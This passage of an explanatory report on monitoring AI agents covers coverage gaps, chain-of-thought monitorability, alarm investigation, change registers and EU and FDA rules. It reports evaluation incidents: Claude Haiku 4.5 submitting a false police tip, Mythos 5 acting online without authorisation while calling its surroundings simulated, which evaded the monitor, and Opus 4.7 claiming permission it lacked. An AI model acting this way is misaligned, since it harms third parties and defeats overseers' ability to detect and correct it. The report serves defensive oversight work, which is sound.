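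Anthropic ran these tests itself and knew what the monitors were supposed to find. The tests cover three incidents with very similar tasks, all from evaluations that deliberately left out the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often the monitors would catch misconduct in customer use.

### Traces that no monitor reads in time

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases, including models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. The company says the real-world impact was minimal.

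The best-known case happened during an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about a real unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and went no further.

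According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic had the trace all that time, but no monitor or person had flagged it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Better monitoring might therefore not have been enough, since a monitor that checked the run only against those instructions could have passed it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

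| Case | Setting | Action | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents announced in July | Evaluation | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to about three months |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Evaluation | January | August | About seven months |
| False police tip | Evaluation | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

UK AISI also had an incident during an evaluation, when a model that had deliberately been given internet access took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and has since added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). None of these cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI comes from customer use, so they can't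 show how often a customer's agent does something similar.

A monitor cannot flag a trace it never receives. Let c be the share of all misconduct that occurs in traces the monitor receives, and r the monitor's recall on those traces. Then

overall recall = c × r

Three of the four incidents that Anthropic now knows about were in the traces it searched first, so even a perfect search of those traces would have found only 75% of the known incidents.

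The share c is a share of misconduct, not of traffic. In March OpenAI said that its monitor covered all but 0.1% of internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. This gap hardly matters if misconduct is spread evenly across traffic, but those setups may also have unusual permissions and less supervision. If a fifth of misconduct happened in the uncovered traffic, the monitor's overall recall could not exceed 80%.

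monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring. Their first claim is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. Only then do they ask whether the monitors would detect a rogue agent and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust, which is a real question because companies often build them from their own models. This order makes sense, because poor coverage limits what even the best monitor can achieve, and coverage is fairly easy to check.

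The shop can check whether its traces are complete by comparing them with records that don't depend on the monitor. Suppose the payment system's ledger shows 5,000 payments by the agent in a month, but the monitored traces contain only 4,940. The other 60 came from runs the monitor doesn't cover, perhaps by an old version of the agent that still answers emails. Similarly, if the provider bills for noticeably more tokens than the traces contain, the shop should find out which runs are missing.

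### What makes an agent monitorable

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. By this definition, the refund agent's payments are much more monitorable than its reasons for refusing claims, because every payment leaves an entry in the ledger. If the agent refuses a claim because the customer sounded rude, that may show up only in its written reasoning.

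Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which "think" in human language offer a chance to detect an intention to misbehave, but warn that this chance may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI's experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability* support the idea that reading a model's reasoning helps detection. Giving a weak monitor access to a strong agent's reasoning improved detection, and the monitor also benefited more from thinking for longer. Operators can sometimes make an agent easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability, but it uses more computing power overall.

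In one of Anthropic's incidents, involving an internal research model, the monitor flagged the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, but not when it could see only the instructions, tool calls and results. The calls alone may not have shown that anyone was coming to harm.

With Mythos 5, the effect was the opposite. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

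People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Two experiments had contributed to the change:

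- Anthropic showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps.
- Researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

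The second result is especially awkward for monitoring, because a large change in what the model wrote about its situation made little difference to what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route.

Asking the agent questions can help, but a reviewer who asks only once could easily get the wrong impression. OpenAI's researchers found that follow-up questions improved monitorability when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the answers. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers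 to ordinary questions and in 27% of its answers to questions that included a promise to keep the answer private.

A reasonable precaution is to run two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that reads only the actions and results, and to investigate if either raises an alarm. Judging by Anthropic's tests, this combination would have flagged all three incidents. It costs roughly twice as much as a single monitor, and its false positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two monitors' rates.

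Written reasoning could also become less valuable as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, the company was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains.

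Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing down their steps, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

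UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

Developers can slow this decline, but they may have reasons not to. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for the quality of its reasoning steps as well as its final answer. Process supervision may make the model safer, but it can require training on the reasoning itself, which may make the reasoning less informative to a monitor. The brief leaves open whether the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of information.

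The shop has no say in how its provider trains models, but whenever it switches to a new one, it can measure the effect on its monitor. It could stage 50 cases of misconduct with each model in a copy of the payment system and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor caught 45 cases with the old model and 35 with the new one, chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 80 comparisons. The shop could then hold more payments for staff approval until it had a monitor that worked with the new model.

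## What happens after an alarm

An alarm about the refund agent shows only that a measure has left its allowed range. Someone at the shop still has to find out why and decide what to do, and there are few established procedures for this. One practitioner told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### From the alarm to the cause

Suppose the alarm goes off on a Saturday. Since Tuesday, the refund rate for damaged goods has risen from the approved 60% to 75%, well outside the shop's limits.

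The person on call should check the data first, because a logging fault can look like a change in the agent's behaviour. If 100 complaints end in 60 refunds and 40 replacements or vouchers, but the log loses half of those 40, the refund rate appears to be 60/80 = 75% instead of 60%. Comparing the traces with the payment ledger and the warehouse's dispatch list would expose the missing runs.

Next, the shop checks the judge and the customers. The number of refunds comes from the ledger, so the judge can't affect it. But the judge model sorts the complaints into "damaged" and "late", and its provider may have updated it. Rescoring the fixed set of human-labelled complaints shows whether the sorting has changed. To rule out a change in the customers, the shop can replay last month's damage complaints through today's agent. If 75% of those old complaints now end in refunds, a change in what customers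 ask for can't be the reason.

Splitting the traffic by type of complaint narrows the search. Half of the shop's damage complaints concern single items such as kettles, and half concern sets, such as six glasses with one broken. The refund rate for single items is still 60%, but for sets it has reached 90%. The nightly probe never raised an alarm because it tests a complaint about a cracked kettle, which is a single item.

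The engineer then looks in the register of changes. The CUSUM total was last at zero on Tuesday morning, but this is only an estimate of when the change began, so the engineer searches from Monday to Wednesday. The register lists three changes in those days: the courier renamed a tracking field, the model's provider announced an infrastructure update, and a colleague shortened the system prompt. The shorter prompt leaves out the instruction to replace only the broken piece of a set, so it is the main suspect. The engineer should still check the other two, even though they look routine, because a routine load-balancing change made Claude's routing fault much worse in 2025.

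A matching date is weak evidence on its own. A better test is to remove the suspected cause and change nothing else. The engineer uses a copy of the payment system to replay recorded complaints about sets, once with each prompt. The agent has also been storing notes since Tuesday, so the engineer repeats both tests with Monday's copy of the memory.

| Refund rate for sets | Monday's memory | Today's memory |
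|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60% | 75% |
| New prompt | 80% | 90% |

With 150 replays per combination, the engineer can reliably tell 60% from 75%. In this example, the new prompt raised refunds by itself, and the notes the agent wrote while using it raised them further. Restoring the old prompt would therefore undo only half the rise.

The shop now has four options. It can accept the new behaviour and record a new baseline, for example if the owner decides that nobody wants five old glasses and one new one. It can restrict the agent by sending complaints about sets to staff. It can roll back the prompt and the memory, or it can stop the agent.

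### Acting before the cause is known

The shop doesn't have to wait for the replays before restricting the agent. It receives about 133 damage complaints a day, so a rise of 15 percentage points means 20 extra refunds a day. At $30 each, they cost $600. Sending the 67 daily complaints about sets to staff takes five and a half hours at five minutes each, or about $170 at $30 an hour. If q is the probability that the alarm is real, restricting the agent pays when

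q × $600 > $170, so q > 28%.

Once the data check has ruled out a logging fault, the probability is almost certainly higher than that.

Some alarms call for immediate action regardless of any calculation. If the agent has paid a customer twice, tried to change its own limits, interfered with its logs or caused any harm that the shop can't reverse, the shop should suspend the relevant tool first and investigate afterwards. Restricting the agent is usually better than stopping it completely, because customers with late parcels can still get an answer.

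Before changing anything, the engineer should save the prompt, settings, tool definitions and memory, because a rollback may end the problem but destroy the evidence of its cause.

### Why a rollback can fail

The old version may no longer exist. If the shop changed models because the provider was about to retire the old one, it can't go back after the retirement date. It needs a fallback it has already tested, such as a second approved model or enough staff to handle complaints by hand for a few days.

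The agent's memory is harder to roll back. Restoring Monday's copy removes the notes that encouraged refunds, but it also removes the record of what the agent has promised customers since, so the agent may offer the same refund again. Deleting only the notes from the affected runs is safer, and the shop can do this if its traces record every note the agent writes. The agent should also check the ledger, not its memory, before it pays anyone.

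A rollback may also fail because the systems around the agent have changed. An old prompt might tell the agent to use a tracking field that the courier has since renamed. The old version may also have had a milder form of the same fault, as OpenAI found when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. After a rollback, the shop should rerun the regression tests and watch the affected slice until the refund rate returns to its normal range.

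### The register of changes

The investigation was quick because somebody had written down what changed and when. The shop could divide responsibility for the agent like this:

| Part | Who approves a change | Evidence needed | What to keep for a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's owner | Regression tests, and the share of staged misconduct that the monitor catches | A tested second model |
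| Prompt | An engineer who didn't write the edit | Both versions on the same complaints | Every earlier version |
| Tools | The owners of the tool and the agent | Tests with wrong, late and missing results | The old interface |
| Permissions | The head of payments | The largest possible loss, and proof that the limits block a forbidden payment | The previous list |
| Memory rules | The agent's owner | Proof that staff can find and delete notes by date | Dated copies |

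Each entry should also include the expected effect of the change. The entry for the shorter prompt included a prediction that refunds would not change. If it had contained only "shorter prompt, two approvals", the shop might have argued for days about whether someone had meant to be more generous with refunds.

The register should also include changes from outside the shop, such as notices from the model's provider, new tracking labels and seasonal sales, even though nobody at the shop approved them.

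A register works only if people can't get around it. The deployment software should block any prompt, tool list or permission file that doesn't match an approved entry, and the agent should have no access to the register. In an emergency, one person should be able to restrict the agent, and a colleague should review the decision the next day.

Once the engineer has confirmed the cause, they turn the failure into a regression test. The shorter prompt passed the old suite because the suite contained only single items. The new test presents a broken glass from a set of six, with the original tool results. It can use the same limit as the nightly kettle probe, fewer than 40 refunds in 50 runs. The faulty prompt has to fail the new test before the shop relies on that test. The engineer should also write versions about plates and cutlery, or the next prompt may handle only glasses correctly.

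### Three changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when edits escape review. In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI attributed this to an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees couldn't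 edit a prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

xAI did publish the prompts. But in July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had been active for 16 hours and had brought outdated instructions back into use, which made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The company said that the underlying model was not the cause, removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt. It didn't call this update unauthorised, so the update may have passed review.

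Outsiders can check only the first of the three promises made in May, and only in part, because a published prompt doesn't prove what the chatbot is running and other code can add instructions to it. The review checks and the monitoring team are internal to xAI, and the main public evidence about them is that they didn't prevent 16 hours of offensive posts two months later. It can also be hard to tell which answers an edit caused. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI did not clarify whether the May edit was also behind Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. If xAI had stored the prompt version with every answer, it could have checked this in minutes.

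### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026, draws on three online workshops that Rao and colleagues ran in April and May 2025. One included 33 specialists from federal agencies, one included 26 outside experts, and one included 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. The researchers also read 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme and identified six kinds of monitoring.

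| Kind of monitoring | Question it answers | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Refund rate for damaged goods |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed calls to the payment system |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Instructions hidden in a customer's photograph |
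| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Refunds that consumer law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more broadly? | Whether some groups of customers get worse offers |

A shop could have an excellent drift monitor and still not know that its refusals confuse people.

The participants' difficulties with **drift** began with how to set a baseline. They also asked what deviation from it should trigger a review and how to recognise a stale model. Correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or missing. One participant asked how drift monitoring changes when it leads quickly to intervention. The refund agent has this problem, because a shop that edits the prompt after every alarm never collects a long record of stable behaviour. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March, lists drift detection as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle, rather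 than as a neglected area.

Logging is difficult when many machines each keep part of the record. Communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant. The shop has a small version of this problem because its traces, the payment ledger and the courier's records may use different clocks. Passing one run ID to all three systems would solve most of it.

Information sharing is probably the least developed part of the response to an alarm. A model's developer doesn't know how a business uses the model unless the business monitors that use and reports back. No central body collects reports of flaws, and each public incident database applies its own criteria. Participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Companies also have little incentive to report their own failures.

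The study shows what practitioners find hard but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. The researchers worked from notes instead of recordings, and the balance of topics reflects who attended. They also accepted papers only up to June 2025, so they couldn't consider most of the newer methods, such as Li's tests for whether a judge has changed.

### European rules on monitoring, incidents and modifications

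Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A refund agent is in neither group, but an agent that decides on personal loans would be in the first. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, even if another company trained the model, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

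The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Rules | Systems covered | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
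| AI Act, high-risk | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, incident reports on models | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| FDA change plans | Medical devices in the United States | Already in use |

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written post-market monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a single format for these plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

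**Incident reporting.** Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Jones Walker (2025) gives the deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on severity. These run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so providers have little incentive to detect incidents quickly. A company that takes seven months to find one, as Anthropic did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, could still report it on time.

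Published sources disagree about when this duty begins. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus probably explains both answers. It kept the start date of the chapter containing Article 73 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty covers no systems until those rules apply.

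After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider that wants to roll back an agent at once should therefore send that notice first and keep a complete copy of the faulty version.

A **substantial modification** is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the initial check against the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

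Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered them. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on the last 12 months of applications, or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist without changing the code, would also count. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate, the answer again depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. If regulators accept very broad descriptions, a drastic change could count as planned.

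An agent with memory fits these rules poorly. Its provider can document in advance that it will learn from past cases, but can hardly determine what it will learn. Schnurr sees a related difficulty with general-purpose agents, which could drift into a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, even if no one deployed them for it.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The date and size of each change can therefore determine whether these rules apply, and a register of changes is the obvious evidence.

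**Incidents involving models.** Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. OpenAI informed the Office about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. By November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

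### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve specified future changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Under the FDA's guidance on AI, the plan should include a description of each planned modification, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan still needs its own review.

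The shop could apply this idea to routine edits by approving in advance any rewording of the prompt that keeps refunds between 55% and 65% in the regression tests, for both single items and sets. Staff could then focus on changes to permissions, which can do more damage.

Approving one system in advance doesn't protect the systems that depend on it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. Its provider recalibrates it on newer data under a pre-declared plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. It may now perform worse, even though nobody has altered it and no single change was a substantial modification. The courier's new tracking labels affected the refund agent in much the same way. The hospital's best protection is to test the whole chain whenever any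 part of it changes.

### Detailed traces, privacy and trade secrets

Each step of the Saturday investigation relied on detailed traces, which contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Removing the names doesn't always hide who the customers are. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a person. For example, a record of two $80 refunds on a $160 order at 10:14 on 3 March would be easy to match to a bank statement. Rao and colleagues also report that companies often can't legally share logs containing personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers can prevent sharing.

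Some companies publish only aggregated figures. These work well for detecting drift, because a refund rate covers thousands of customers without identifying any of them, but they can hide individual unauthorised actions. If a shop withholds figures for every group of fewer than 20 customers, its published figures will never show an isolated double payment. To find single actions, an outside auditor needs access to individual traces or has to send the shop a test to run and receive only the result.

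Other arrangements keep the traces inside the company and let outsiders read them there. The embedded evaluators that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose would work this way. The Omnibus gives the AI Office similar access by law to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and retain relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors. It may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, and must consider confidentiality when it publishes a decision. These safeguards answer much of the usual objection about trade secrets, though the Office has yet to show how it will use its powers.

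The shop has no such powers over its model's provider, but it rarely needs the provider's confidential details. After an alarm, it would help a great deal to know whether anything in the serving system changed between Monday and Wednesday. The provider can answer yes or no without revealing its hardware or code, and the shop could ask for a contract that requires the provider to answer.

If the shop deletes the text of its traces after a few months, it may discover a slow drift only after the relevant complaints are gone. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but this will apply to a lender and not to the shop. A reasonable compromise is to suspend deletion after an alarm for the affected slice only, until the investigation ends. On that Saturday, the shop would keep the complaints about broken sets since Monday, along with a matching sample from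 the month before, and delete the rest as usual.
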